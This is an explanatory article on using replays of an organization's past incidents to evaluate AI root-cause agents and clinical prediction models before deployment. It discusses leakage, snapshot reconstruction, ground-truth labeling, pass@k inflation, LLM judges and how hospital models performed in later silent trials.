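# Replaying an organization's past incidents to test AI tools before deployment

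## What is an incident replay, and what is it meant to prove?

An incident replay tests an AI tool on events that have already happened. An organization picks a past incident, such as a website outage, a break-in to its network or a patient who deteriorated on a ward, and gives the tool only the information that staff had at the time. The organization then compares the tool's answer with what investigators found out afterwards. Replays are appealing because the events are on file, the answers are already known, and a wrong answer in a test harms nobody. Organizations mostly run them when deciding whether to adopt a tool or swap their current version for a newer one.

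An incident, broadly defined, is any recorded event in which something went wrong or nearly did, with a later finding about its cause or outcome. People who run online services use a narrower definition. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI for running such services, defines an incident as a period in which a service misses one of its operating targets or is at credible risk of missing one.

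Suppose a hosting company, which runs the servers behind other firms' websites, is thinking of buying an AI tool that names the cause of an outage. It has 200 resolved outages on file. For each one, its engineers rebuild a point-in-time snapshot of the logs, alerts, configuration files and recent code changes as they stood when the first alarm went off. They run the tool on every snapshot and compare the cause it names with the cause in the company's own report, which serves as the ground truth. The tool names the right cause in 150 outages, or 75%. Engineers often call this a backtest, a general word for testing a method on past data to show how it would have done.

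In June 2024, Meta described using a replay to test a tool that searches thousands of code changes for the one that caused a fault. Its engineers ran the tool on past investigations, using the information available when each began. In 42% of them, the change responsible was among the five that the tool suggested.

"Among the five" matters because a success rate depends on what the scorers accept as right. Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest condition in the chain that an operator could have acted on. In their example, a new release of a payment service stores data in memory without limit. The service stalls, the checkout page retries its slow payments, and the extra traffic slows everything further. Restarting a machine helps for a while, but the release is the cause. The answer "the payment service is short of memory" would be partly right, and scorers can reasonably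 differ on whether to accept it. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a newer system that investigates outages at Meta, reports two scores for this reason. The system found the exact cause in 45% of its scored investigations and a useful direction in 60%. The hosting company's 75% is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two its engineers were counting.

### Regression test or forecast

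The hosting company can put its 200 outages to two quite different uses. One is a regression test, which asks whether a new version breaks what used to work. Suppose the vendor ships an update, the engineers rerun the 200 outages, and the score drops from 150 to 141. They look at the individual outages and see that the update lost 14 and gained 5. For this purpose it hardly matters whether the old outages resemble next year's, since both versions faced the same ones, and if the outages are too easy they are too easy for both. (The protection is not complete. If only the newer version's language model had read about the outages during training, the comparison would be unfair.)

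Replays are routinely used for regression testing, which checks whether a change has made a tool worse. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, replays its full set of past investigations every week. In *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, Barton describes a change to the company's own agent that looked great on a small subset of cases, but testing on the full set showed that it had made the agent worse. (SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping online services running.) Another variant, which *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls mock replay, feeds recorded data from real investigations to a new model and checks whether it reaches the same verdict as the old one. This measures only whether the two models agree, and they can both be wrong.

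A good regression suite is also a poor guide to how often a tool will succeed on new incidents, because of how its tasks are chosen. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends that such suites have a pass rate near 100%, so that any decline signals a fault, and that teams fill them with tasks the system has already learned to pass. If the hosting company kept only the 150 outages that its tool got right, the tool would score 100% on them, but that score would not predict next year's success rate.

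Replays are also used to forecast how often a tool will be right next year. Rootly (2025), a vendor of incident-management software, tells buyers that "the best way to predict future performance is to analyze past events", and suggests replaying five to ten resolved incidents and looking for a tool that is right more than four times out of five. Five incidents are too few to support such a forecast, because a tool that is right only half the time will get at least four of the five correct by chance in almost one trial out of five.

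Engineers who run replays for a living tend to be more careful about what they conclude. Ghosh and colleagues use replay to compare versions of their system, but they don't conclude from it that an updated version will do better in future investigations. They write that this stronger claim needs a test on later incidents that were not used to draft or replay the update. A buyer, however, needs to know how the tool will perform in future. Knowing that version 2 beats version 1 doesn't help a company much when it has to decide whether to trust either of them during a live incident.

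### Tools that score, diagnose or act

How much a replay can prove also depends on what the tool does. Some tools score risk, such as a hospital model that might read each patient's chart every hour and estimate the probability of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Replay suits such a model well because the model needs the same fields from every chart, and the old charts contain them. The hospital computes the scores and checks which patients developed sepsis.

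Other tools, like the one in the hosting example, diagnose incidents. Many of these are now AI agents, programs in which a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) chooses actions, such as running a search or opening a log, and acts on the results. In a replay, an agent can open only the logs that somebody saved, so a sensible but unusual line of inquiry may need a log that is missing. Ghosh and colleagues replay saved responses from Meta's monitoring systems, and they acknowledge that no replay can recover evidence that nobody kept.

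Tools that act are the hardest to test by replay, because once a tool restarts a server, blocks an account or reroutes traffic, the incident record can no longer show what would happen next. For example, a hosting company may know what happened after its engineers restarted a database at 3:10, but not what would have happened if a tool had restarted it at 2:50.

There is correspondingly little evidence for tools that act on a system. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and sorted them by what each had actually done under evaluation. Fourteen only gave advice, six investigated on their own but couldn't change anything, and two could alter a running system. Neither of those two had been tested in a controlled comparison of outcomes in real operation. The survey explains that testing such a tool properly means exposing a live service to its mistakes. This matters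 to buyers because one product can do more than one of these jobs. If the hosting company's tool both names causes and applies fixes, the 75% is evidence only of how well it names causes.

### The ladder of evidence

Researchers rank tests by how closely they resemble real use. Much of the vocabulary for this comes from medicine, where people have checked prediction models against new patients for decades.

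The weakest kind of replay uses a random split. The hosting company shuffles its 200 outages, lets the vendor tune the tool on 140 of them and tests it on the other 60. A fault from March can then land in the test set while its repeat from April is in the tuning set, so the tool learns from information it wouldn't have had in March. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that a researcher who dislikes the result can also reshuffle until a better one turns up.

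Temporal validation tests a tool on incidents that happened after the ones used to tune it. For example, the vendor tunes the tool on outages up to the end of 2025, and the company tests it on those of 2026. *Framework for personalized prediction of treatment response in relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis* rebuilt an earlier group's models on French patient records. It replaced that group's random split of the data with a split by date because doctors would apply such a model to future patients, and a random split hides changes in care and diagnosis over the years.

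In external validation, the test cases come from somewhere else. The vendor has tuned the tool on outages at other firms, and the hosting company tests it on its own. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) treats temporal validation as one form of external validation, but the distinction matters to a buyer. Good results at thirty other companies suggest that a tool works in many settings, but the buyer needs to know whether it will work at its own company next year. A test on the buyer's own later incidents may be better evidence of that, even though it covers only one setting. Both kinds of test are less common than one might hope. *Before Sepsis Strikes* reviewed 45 studies on predicting sepsis and its complications after major abdominal surgery, and only 15 had tested their main model strictly on a later period, at another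 center or through independent investigators.

A silent trial, or shadow mode, tests a tool on live cases instead of past ones. The hosting company connects the tool to its real alerts for three months and sends the answers to a file that the engineers on call cannot see. The tool has to handle whatever problems occur, but its answers cannot affect events. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants whose performance fell to chance level when tested this way. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covered 75 such evaluations from 2015 to 2025 and found no formal guidelines for conducting them. Far more of the studies reported technical scores than reported checking the tool's output against an answer established on site.

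The top level is live use, where the company's engineers see the tool's answer during an outage and decide what to do with it. Some organizations go further and let the tool act first, with staff checking afterwards. Either way, the result depends on both the tool and the people, so a correct diagnosis doesn't help if nobody believes it.

A replay can sit on any of the first three rungs, depending on which incidents go into it and what the vendor built the tool on. It cannot reach the silent trial, because the incidents are over. Zhao and colleagues rank replay above tests on artificial faults, since the incidents are real, and below shadow mode, since replay "retains hindsight". They also say that nobody should claim more than the highest rung tested will support. That seems right as a rule of caution, but it leaves open the empirical question of how well a result on a lower rung predicts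 the result on a higher one, which matters a great deal to buyers.

### AUROC, F1 and calibration

The hosting company's 75% is the share of answers that were right. Studies of risk-scoring tools, which provide much of the evidence on how past results compare with later ones, use other measures.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a tool ranks cases by risk. Suppose a tool scores five servers for their risk of failure. It gives 0.9 and 0.4 to the two that later fail, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three that stay up. Pairing each failed server with each healthy one gives six pairs, and the failed server has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

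Calculating F1 requires a cut-off above which the tool raises an alarm. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant, tested on 894 women. With the cut-off at 10%, the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had a malignant tumor, and missed another 20 who did. So 72% of its alarms were right, and it found 95% of the malignant tumors. F1 is a kind of average of these two shares that leans towards the lower one, and in this case it is 0.82. The paper advises against relying on F1, partly because it ignores the 296 women whom the model correctly cleared.

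Calibration is how closely a tool's probabilities match the rate at which the predicted events happen. If a tool gives each of 100 servers a 10% risk of failure, about ten should fail. A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. The ovarian model had an AUROC of 0.91, yet there were 23% more malignant tumors than its probabilities implied. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but nearly every woman with cancer would appear to be at low risk.

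### What the replay score estimates

The hosting company's 75% replay score estimates the share of next year's outages in which the tool will name the right cause, with staff using it as they really would. If the tool then scored 60% on live outages, the performance gap would be 15 percentage points.

A replay score is less reliable than it looks, because a language model can answer the same case differently on different runs. Anthropic therefore advises running each task several times. It calculates that a tool with a 75% chance of success per attempt will succeed on three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time.

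The estimate can miss for several reasons, and more than one of them can apply at once:

- The reconstruction may be unfaithful, with logs missing that the engineers had, or with the clutter cleared away that they had to search through.
- Information may leak to the tool that it would not have in real use, such as a note naming the cause that an engineer added to the file the next morning.
- The company may have tried a dozen tools or settings on the same 200 outages and kept the best scorer, whose score then owes something to luck.
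- The 200 outages may not be typical, since an outage enters the file only if somebody noticed it, solved it and wrote it up.
- Things change over time, so a company that moves to a new database next spring will have outages unlike any in its file.
- The tool itself affects events once staff can see its answers, because they investigate differently, and a tool that acts alters the outage directly.
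- Chance plays a part, as a different 200 outages from the same company would have given a somewhat different score, by several points either way.

Leakage and picking the top-scoring tool nearly always make a tool look better than it is. The other problems can raise or lower its score. For example, a snapshot with half its logs missing makes a tool look worse than it is.

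## How is a replay built from an organization's records?

Some of the errors that make a replay inaccurate arise while engineers are building it. A replay takes six steps: choose the incidents, set the moment at which the tool starts, rebuild the point-in-time snapshot, write the ground truth, run the tool several times and grade the answers. Datadog has published one of the more detailed accounts of doing this at scale, in which Barton describes the platform the company uses to test Bits Investigation, its AI agent for finding the causes of outages.

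Datadog's engineers first tested each of the agent's tools separately, but those tests couldn't catch cases where the agent fetched the right signals from several tools and then combined them wrongly. They also reran live investigations, but the systems kept changing, and an investigation couldn't be rerun once its data had expired. So they built a platform that stores each investigation as a "label", which contains the root cause and a "world snapshot" of the signals available when the problem occurred. The agent can query the snapshot but never sees the root cause.

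### Choosing the incidents and the starting moment

An incident with no settled cause can't be used for scoring. Ghosh and colleagues leave out any case at Meta that lacks a reliable account of the cause or enough of a record to check their agent's claims, counting it as neither a success nor a failure. This is reasonable, but their 45% and 60% therefore apply only to incidents that somebody eventually understood. The hosting company's 75% has the same limit, and the outages its engineers never explained may well be the ones where help would have been most useful.

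Datadog's engineers first wrote labels by hand from the company's own alerts, but this took too much of their time for the number of labels it produced. The company then started turning customers' feedback on live investigations into labels, and the rate of labeling rose about tenfold. The platform can split results by technology, type of problem and difficulty, which is useful because a single average can hide large differences. Meta's agent, for example, found the exact cause in 55% of incidents involving infrastructure, hardware or networks, but in only 25% of those that came from rolling out experiments.

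The first alarm is the obvious place to start a replay, but its recorded time may be wrong. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI agents on past incidents at Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which runs driverless mining trucks. People there often write the incident ticket in the field after the truck has stopped, so the time on it can be several minutes late, but the analysis needs the time of the fault to within a few seconds. The system therefore searches the logs for the last moment of normal operation and the first error, and uses them to set the period to examine.

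The starting moment also decides how much evidence the tool has and when its answer arrives. If the hosting company's staff would in practice have started the tool at 2:40 but the replay starts it at 3:00, the tool gets 20 minutes of extra logs. A replay that ignores elapsed time gives credit for answers that would have come after the engineers had fixed the outage. Ghosh and colleagues treat speed as part of the quality of a diagnosis for this reason. At Meta, their agent typically takes about 15 minutes to reach a conclusion and sometimes 24 or more. They now also start it from early alerts, before anyone has formally opened an incident, which makes its output available about half an hour sooner at the median. A replay that starts the agent only after an incident is opened would therefore test a somewhat different tool.

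### Rebuilding the snapshot

Most of the evidence about an outage is telemetry, meaning the measurements, logs and request records that running systems produce. Monitoring systems delete it after a limited time. Datadog's snapshots store the queries an agent would need and a reconstruction of how the signals were related, but not the raw data.

The early snapshots contained only the signals tied to the root cause, and the agent did better on them than in real investigations. Barton compares this to "an open-book exam with only the relevant pages". If the snapshot of a database outage contains little besides the database's logs, the agent hardly has to search for the cause. Datadog's snapshots now also include components that had no part in the failure but belong to the same platform or team, or have a similar name.

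The company couldn't widen the old snapshots because the telemetry had expired, so it had to discard many labels and build new ones with a broader scope. The pass rate fell by roughly 11% and the number of labels by 35%.

Barton writes that the change made the evaluations "predictive of production behavior", but this is the company's account of its own product, and the article doesn't compare replay scores with live results. The clutter may not explain all of the 11% fall in the pass rate, because the set of labels shrank by a third at the same time. If the discarded labels were easier or harder than the rest, removing them would also have changed the pass rate. Barton doesn't specify whether the fall is 11 percentage points or 11% of the earlier rate.

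Some independent evidence supports the idea that clutter matters. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, ran six open language models on recorded faults in two software applications, withholding one kind of data at a time. Leaving out measurements or logs made the diagnoses worse. Leaving out traces, the records of requests passing between services, often made them better, because the many trace alerts obscured rarer and more useful signals. A snapshot builder who removes such material makes the incident easier to diagnose, perhaps unintentionally.

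The snapshot needs more than telemetry. Ghosh and colleagues point out that later changes to permissions, data formats and system layout can alter what a piece of evidence means. They therefore replay an incident with the versions of the model, instructions and knowledge base in use at the time, and they hide the reviewed cause and later discussion from the agent. Volvo's engineers similarly restored software code to its state just before the fix.

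A replay must also distinguish a query that finds nothing from one that can't be answered. Meta's agent may count a valid query that returns nothing as evidence against a theory, but not a query that times out or that the system refuses. If the hosting company never saved its payment service's log, and the replay answers a request for that log with an empty page, the tool may conclude that the service had no errors, a mistake it would not have made during the real incident.

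### Writing the ground truth

As with the payment service that was short of memory, somebody has to decide how far the label should trace the cause. *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team*, an earlier Datadog article (Shan and Ratchford), describes a program that kept crashing and restarting. An early version of the agent reported that the program had run out of memory, which the article calls "superficially correct". A newer version found that a burst of abnormally large messages had used up the memory. The label has to include the messages to distinguish the two versions, because both pass if it stops at "out of memory".

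At Datadog, the agent itself, Bits, now does much of this work. It reads a customer's feedback, gathers related signals and turns a remark such as "it was slow" into a statement about delays in a particular service. It then drafts the chain of events from the alert to the cause. Reviewers check the drafts, though Datadog has reduced their role as its confidence has grown, and labels with a low confidence score still go to a person. Barton reports that the time needed to validate a label fell by more than 95% in a week, and that the quality of the stated causes rose by roughly 30%. One concern is that Bits is helping to write the answers for its own test. If it tends to stop one step short of the real cause, its labels may have the same flaw, and the replay will then count the shallow answer as right. Datadog compared the labels with human judgments in several studies, but Barton gives no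 figures from them.

People who write incident reports by hand have reasons to leave things out. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) collects 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. One covers an hour in April 2022 when Gmail delivered mail late around the world. Google attributes the delay to a configuration change that adversely affected how Gmail manages traffic, but doesn't name the change. A tool that identified the exact setting would score no higher against this report than one that guessed "a bad configuration change", which is a fairly safe guess for any outage. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the stated causes reflect what engineers choose to document under operational and disclosure constraints.

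Even picking the cause out of a finished report involves judgment. Two of the researchers did this independently for each report and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was about 0.9 for the Microsoft and Google reports, but only 0.63 to 0.64 for GitHub and Atlassian. Broad categories are easier to assign consistently. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 incidents into four groups, such as infrastructure failures and operational failures, and a second round of labeling on 31 of them matched the original in about 90% of cases (kappa 0.89). But an engineer can't tell what to fix from a label like "infrastructure failure".

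The ground truth can also include hindsight, because the people who write it know how the incident turned out. Ghosh and colleagues note that incident reports mix what responders could observe at the time with conclusions they reached later. If the hosting company learns from the manufacturer a week after an outage that a faulty batch of disks caused it, no tool could have known that at 3:15 on the night, yet every tool that misses it will be scored as wrong. Meta's credit for a useful direction partly addresses this. Another score, groundedness, measures whether the agent's claims follow from the evidence it cites, and it averaged 80%. An agent that guesses the right cause can do well on the exact-cause score and badly on groundedness.

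Hindsight affects the graders as well. The Volvo experts could see the actual fix when they judged the AI's work, and may have helped repair some of the faults themselves. Seegers and colleagues list this as a threat to their results, since a timeline of events looks more helpful to someone who already knows which entry to look at. They also had only one fix per incident to compare against, though other repairs might have worked.

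### Running the tool several times

Engineers who run each case several times have to decide how to combine the results, and one common method makes the tool look better than it is.

If a tool has a 50% chance of naming the right cause of an outage on each run, the chance that it fails three times in a row is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is 87.5%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the general formula for a single case, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success per run and k is the number of runs. Researchers call this measure pass@k. It's a fair measure when something can check each attempt and discard the bad ones, as an automatic test can for code. The engineer on call at the hosting company has no such check. She runs the tool once and has a 50% chance of a right answer. If she runs it three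 times, she may get three different causes and still has to work out which is right.

AWS's *From AI agent prototype to product* describes a test of Amazon's own incident-investigation agent in which a service has lost its permission to use a message queue. The agent found the cause in one run out of three, which gives the scenario a perfect pass@3 score because one success in three is enough. AWS's engineers planted the fault, so this isn't a replay, but pass@3 is calculated the same way for replays. The table also gives the share of successful runs, 0.33, in the next column, though a buyer who sees only the pass@3 column might be misled.

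The formula applies to each incident separately, and the inflation depends on how the successes are spread. If the hosting company's tool solved 100 of the 200 outages every time and the other 100 never, it would score 50% whether it had one run or needed only one success in three. If it had an even chance on every outage, the scores would be 50% and 87.5%. Real tools seem to fall in between. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software repair tasks. One agent succeeded on 34.4% of single attempts, on 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, and on 15.5% all five times. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 88% at least once in five attempts.

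More recent models have the same problem. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as processing a refund or changing a booking, and ran each task 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 52% of single attempts. It completed 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts and 11% of them every time. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate on single attempts, 66.5%, and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times.

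Repeated runs also show how much a score varies when nothing in the setup changes. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. Setting the model's temperature (the control for randomness in its output) to zero didn't remove the variation. With 200 outages instead of 500 tasks, the spread would be about 1.6 times as wide, other things being equal. The hosting company would do best to report the single-run success rate, averaged over several runs, along with the spread.

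Many studies count a tool as right if the true cause is among its top three suggestions. This is fair if staff will see all three, but it also rewards guessing. One of the data sets that Riddell and colleagues used has five types of fault, so a random guess at the type is right 20% of the time, and three different guesses include the right type 60% of the time. Their smallest model got 64% on the top-three measure, only slightly better than guessing.

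### Grading the answers

An explanation is harder to grade than a file name. The Volvo study, published in November 2026, graded both in the same answers.

Seegers and colleagues took 12 solved incidents, chosen for variety, each with a ticket and a recording from the truck. Their system has up to five specialist agents examine the evidence in separate sessions, using different methods, and merges their theories into a ranked list. For comparison, they ran a single agent with the same model and tools. The full system had the faulty file among its top three theories in 10 of the 12 incidents, and the single agent did in 8. The median cost per incident was $8.69 for the full system and $0.94 for the single agent. They warn that a gap of two cases may only be variation between runs.

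Two engineers from the team that maintains the driving software then rated the full system's 36 theories from 1 to 5, without seeing how the system had ranked them. A rating of 4 meant that the theory named the right defect and would lead to a fix in the right place, even if the explanation was incomplete. One expert gave at least a 4 to some theory in 9 of the incidents (75%), and the other in 4 (33%). The more lenient expert also accepted every theory that the stricter one accepted. With only one expert, the study would have reported just one of these percentages.

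The file score and the expert ratings also diverged, and one incident helps explain why. In a test of the protection against rollovers, a truck stopped itself because its trailer was tilted too far while it was unloading. After a remote restart, it finished unloading with the trailer still tilted. The restart had created a new tilt monitor, which reported a safe angle until a timer ran out, and the truck finished before then. In its first theory, the single agent identified the correct function but attributed the failure to the tilt limits and left out the restart. An engineer who followed that theory would have opened the correct file but might have made a change that didn't fix the problem.

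Similarly, in three of the 12 incidents, the full system named a file or module that the real fix had changed, but neither expert accepted its explanation because the mechanism was wrong. In a fourth incident, both experts accepted the top theory although it matched no location in the fix, which was spread over 17 files. The totals of 10 and 9 are close, but they cover different incidents. Code location is an easy and objective measure of whether a tool has narrowed the search. The equivalent for the hosting company would be naming the right service, which shouldn't count as finding the cause.

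A computer can also compare the tool's explanation with the written one, by counting shared words or by using a language model to measure how close the texts are in meaning. Tran and colleagues give an example of a wrong explanation that scored highly. In July 2022, Google's customers couldn't attach files to support requests. The written cause was that file uploads failed due to a configuration change in a load balancer, a system that spreads traffic across servers. The model answered that file uploads had failed, likely because of a problem with "the backend service, API, or database". Written causes often have the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom. The incident summary given to the model already described A, so the model could get most of the marks by repeating it, without identifying B.

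This was a general pattern. The researchers checked 375 stated causes by hand, from three models, and found 99 of them correct, or 26.4%. Only seven of those matched the written cause precisely. The same three models had average similarity scores of about 79 to 82 out of 100. (They worked from a title and a short summary, with no access to logs, so the 26.4% is a poor guide to what an agent with proper tools could do.)

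Many developers now use a language model as the judge. At AWS, the judge reads the ground truth and the agent's report, and passes the report only if it identifies the right cause and supports it with the right evidence. Seegers and colleagues tested two such judges, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, by having them rate the same theories as the experts, under the same rules.

| Pair of raters | Gave a theory the same score | Agreed on whether an incident was solved |
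|---|---|---|
| Lenient expert and strict expert | 31% | 7 of 12 |
| Lenient expert and Claude Sonnet 5 | 28% | 12 of 12 |
| Lenient expert and GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 8 of 12 |
| Strict expert and Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 7 of 12 |
| Strict expert and GPT-5.6 Terra | 39% | 9 of 12 |

The judges rarely gave the same score as an expert, and the experts rarely gave the same score as each other. On whether an incident was solved, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the lenient expert every time. However, Claude Sonnet 5 had also produced the theories, and language models can favor their own output, so this agreement is less reassuring than it seems. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 9 of the 12 incidents as solved, while GPT-5.6 Terra counted 5, close to the strict expert's 4. An organization that picks one of these judges is therefore also choosing how strict the scoring will be.

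Ghosh and colleagues checked Meta's AI judge against two experts who rated a sample of investigations without seeing its scores. The experts settled their disagreements before anyone compared their ratings with the judge's, so the comparison tests whether the judge matches their agreed view. It doesn't measure how much the experts had differed beforehand, which was the larger source of doubt at Volvo.

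## How well have hospital tools held up on later patients?

A replay score based on careful reconstruction and grading fairly measures how a tool does on past incidents, but not necessarily how it will do on later ones. Hospitals have been testing how well tools do on later cases for longer than most organizations have. Most of the tools in their studies score risk, so the results are usually reported as an AUROC.

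### An infection model at Michigan

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) is one of the most careful older comparisons. It reports on a model at University of Michigan Health that makes a daily estimate of each patient's risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. The team built the model from 175,934 hospital stays between 2013 and 2017 and scored it on 25,341 past stays from July 2019 to June 2020. They then ran it in a silent trial on 26,864 new stays from July 2020 to June 2021. The AUROC was 0.778 on the past stays and 0.767 in the live trial, a gap of 0.011.

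The patients and their care changed between the tests, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The data also reached the model by a different route. The past test used data from a research archive, which receives hospital records between a day and a week late, after several rounds of processing. A live model needs data sooner, so the team built a feed with a delay of under eight hours.

To separate the two effects, the team went back after the live year and pulled the same stays out of the archive. This produced a third score, 0.783, for the later patients with the archive's version of their data. The gap then splits in two:

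- Change in patients and care: 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005
- Change in data access: 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016

The model did slightly better on the later patients than on the earlier ones when both sets of data came from the archive, so the whole loss came from the live feed. But these differences are small compared with the uncertainty. There were only 157 infections in the first year and 188 in the second, and the 95% confidence interval for the total gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so there may have been no gap.

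The finding that data access mattered most also applies only to ranking. Ötles and colleagues judged the probabilities by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for an infection, 0 for none). Lower is better. The score was 0.163 for the past year, 0.186 for the later year's archived data and 0.189 for its live data, so nearly all of the worsening came with the change of year. The researchers call the calibration fair, but a model that gave every patient the average risk of 0.7% would have scored about 0.007. The model's probabilities must have been far too high in both years.

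Staff can also notice a difference in a tool's alarms when the gap in AUROC is small. The team set an alarm threshold using scores from 2018-19. Of the patients flagged, 3.6% caught the infection in the year of past data and 2.6% did in the live year. Nurses following up the alarms would have found about one infection in every 28 alarms in the first of those years and one in every 38 in the live year.

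The researchers found that, among the problems with the live feed, medication records from earlier stays hurt performance most. When they replaced the live values with the archived ones for the first half of the year, the AUROC rose from 0.769 to 0.787. One reason the values differed is that hospital records keep changing after they are first entered. Doctors cancel or alter drug orders, and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. The live and archived data pipelines also processed patient locations inconsistently, a mistake the team could fix. The live feed failed on 10 of the 356 days.

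The archive did not accurately show what the records contained at the time. The hosting company can have the same problem if it rebuilds its 200 outages from a database that engineers tidy up after each incident. Ötles and colleagues' remedy was to rely on records that change less, such as the drugs nurses gave instead of the drugs doctors ordered. Their third score is also worth copying. After a silent trial, the hosting company could replay the same outages from its archive. Any difference between the trial and replay scores would come from the way it rebuilds the past or from the tool's ordinary variation between runs.

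### A language-model agent that reads clinical notes

The Michigan model used a fairly simple formula with thousands of yes-or-no inputs. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test of something closer to the agents that companies now buy. The study involved cancer patients in Boston taking drugs that release the immune system against tumors. Up to 40% of such patients suffer side effects in which the immune system attacks healthy organs. The evidence is often buried in doctors' notes, so the team built a system on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, to look for six of these side effects, including inflammation of the lungs, liver and heart. The system also records how severe each event was, whether the doctor blamed the drug and how sure the doctor was.

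On 263 past notes, the system detected current events with an F1 of 0.92. The team then connected it to the hospital's records for a silent trial from May to July 2025 and reported an F1 of 0.72 to 0.79 on 884 notes. The two scores don't measure the same thing, so the difference between them doesn't show how much performance changed.

The 0.92 score measures only whether a note describes a current event of a given type. The live scores pool the answers to three questions, about severity, blame and certainty, with each answer reduced to yes or no. The pooled score is 0.72 for current events and 0.79 for past events that a note mentions. The pooling probably doesn't explain the drop, because on the old notes the system scored between 0.91 and 0.94 on each of the three questions, for both current and past events. A pooled score on the old notes would presumably also have been in the low 0.90s.

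The way the scores were averaged may matter more. For the old notes, each F1 is the mean of two scores, one for recognizing events and one for recognizing their absence. The second tends to be high, since most notes don't describe any given side effect. The paper describes no such averaging for the live scores. If those count only events, part of the drop comes from the change in scoring. For example, a system that scored 0.72 on events and 0.98 on their absence would get 0.85 by the first method and 0.72 by the second. The real system very likely did worse on live notes, as Gallifant and colleagues conclude, but it is hard to tell by how much.

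The team thinks the drop probably reflects several changes. They had developed the system on a curated set of several hundred notes, while the live notes came later, used different templates and more varied language, and covered a wider range of patients. This is plausible, but the team did not calculate an equivalent of Michigan's third score, so nobody knows how much each change contributed. The ground truth also changed somewhat, because one research assistant labeled 782 of the 884 live notes alone. The team had also chosen the best of several models and designs by comparing them on the same 263 notes, which tends to inflate the winner's score.

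The study also measured whether the tool helped people. Seventeen research staff reviewed notes with and without it, and the median time per note fell from 428 seconds to 242. They also agreed with each other much more, though the researchers suspect this was because they anchored on the same suggestions. All 20 notes came from the old collection, on which the system performed best. The live system would make more mistakes, which staff might miss or spend some of the saved time correcting.

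### Two kidney models that got much worse

Some older hospital models' performance fell far more on later patients. A model at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford estimated which children would develop chronic kidney disease in the 3 to 12 months after a hospital stay. *Monitoring Approaches for a Pediatric Chronic Kidney Disease Machine Learning Model* (Morse, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUROC of 0.76 on past data from 4,879 admissions between 2014 and 2018. The hospital then ran the model silently on 1,270 admissions from April to September 2019. When the outcomes came in a year later, the AUROC was 0.63.

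The researchers report the fall as statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the later score is based on very few patients. The hospital draws children from a wide area, many of whom go elsewhere for later care, and 890 of the 1,270 had too little follow-up data to classify. Of the remaining 380, only 20 had the disease. With so few cases, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.50 to 0.76 for an AUROC of 0.63, so the true figure could be close to chance or close to the original score.

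Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, had affected 37.7% of the children in the past data but only 19.1% of those in the silent trial. Morse and colleagues suggest that staff had become better at preventing it because the hospital had joined a prevention program in 2016. The way children were selected may also have contributed. The past data included only those who later had at least two follow-up blood tests, but the live model had to score every child because nobody can know at discharge who will have those tests. If children with damaged kidneys are more likely to return for tests, the past data would contain too many of them. Both AUROCs cover only children with follow-up, so this selection can't by itself explain why the AUROC fell. The hosting company makes a similar selection when it replays only the outages that somebody later explained.

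Waiting a year for outcomes is a serious drawback, so the team also tried two checks that don't need them. They compared the model's 75 inputs between the past and live admissions, and 66 differed significantly. They also trained a second model to tell past admissions from live ones. It should do no better than chance if the two groups are alike, but it reached an AUROC of 0.71. A year before the outcomes were known, these checks showed that the patients had changed. That is a reason to doubt the model, but the size of a change in inputs doesn't reliably predict how much a model's performance will drop.

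The blocked-kidney model at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children had the worst result. It uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. *The silent trial*, published in 2022, gives an AUROC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, which covered 1,643 kidneys from 294 patients. In the silent trial, from August to December 2020, the model flagged all 523 kidneys as blocked, and its AUROC was 0.50.

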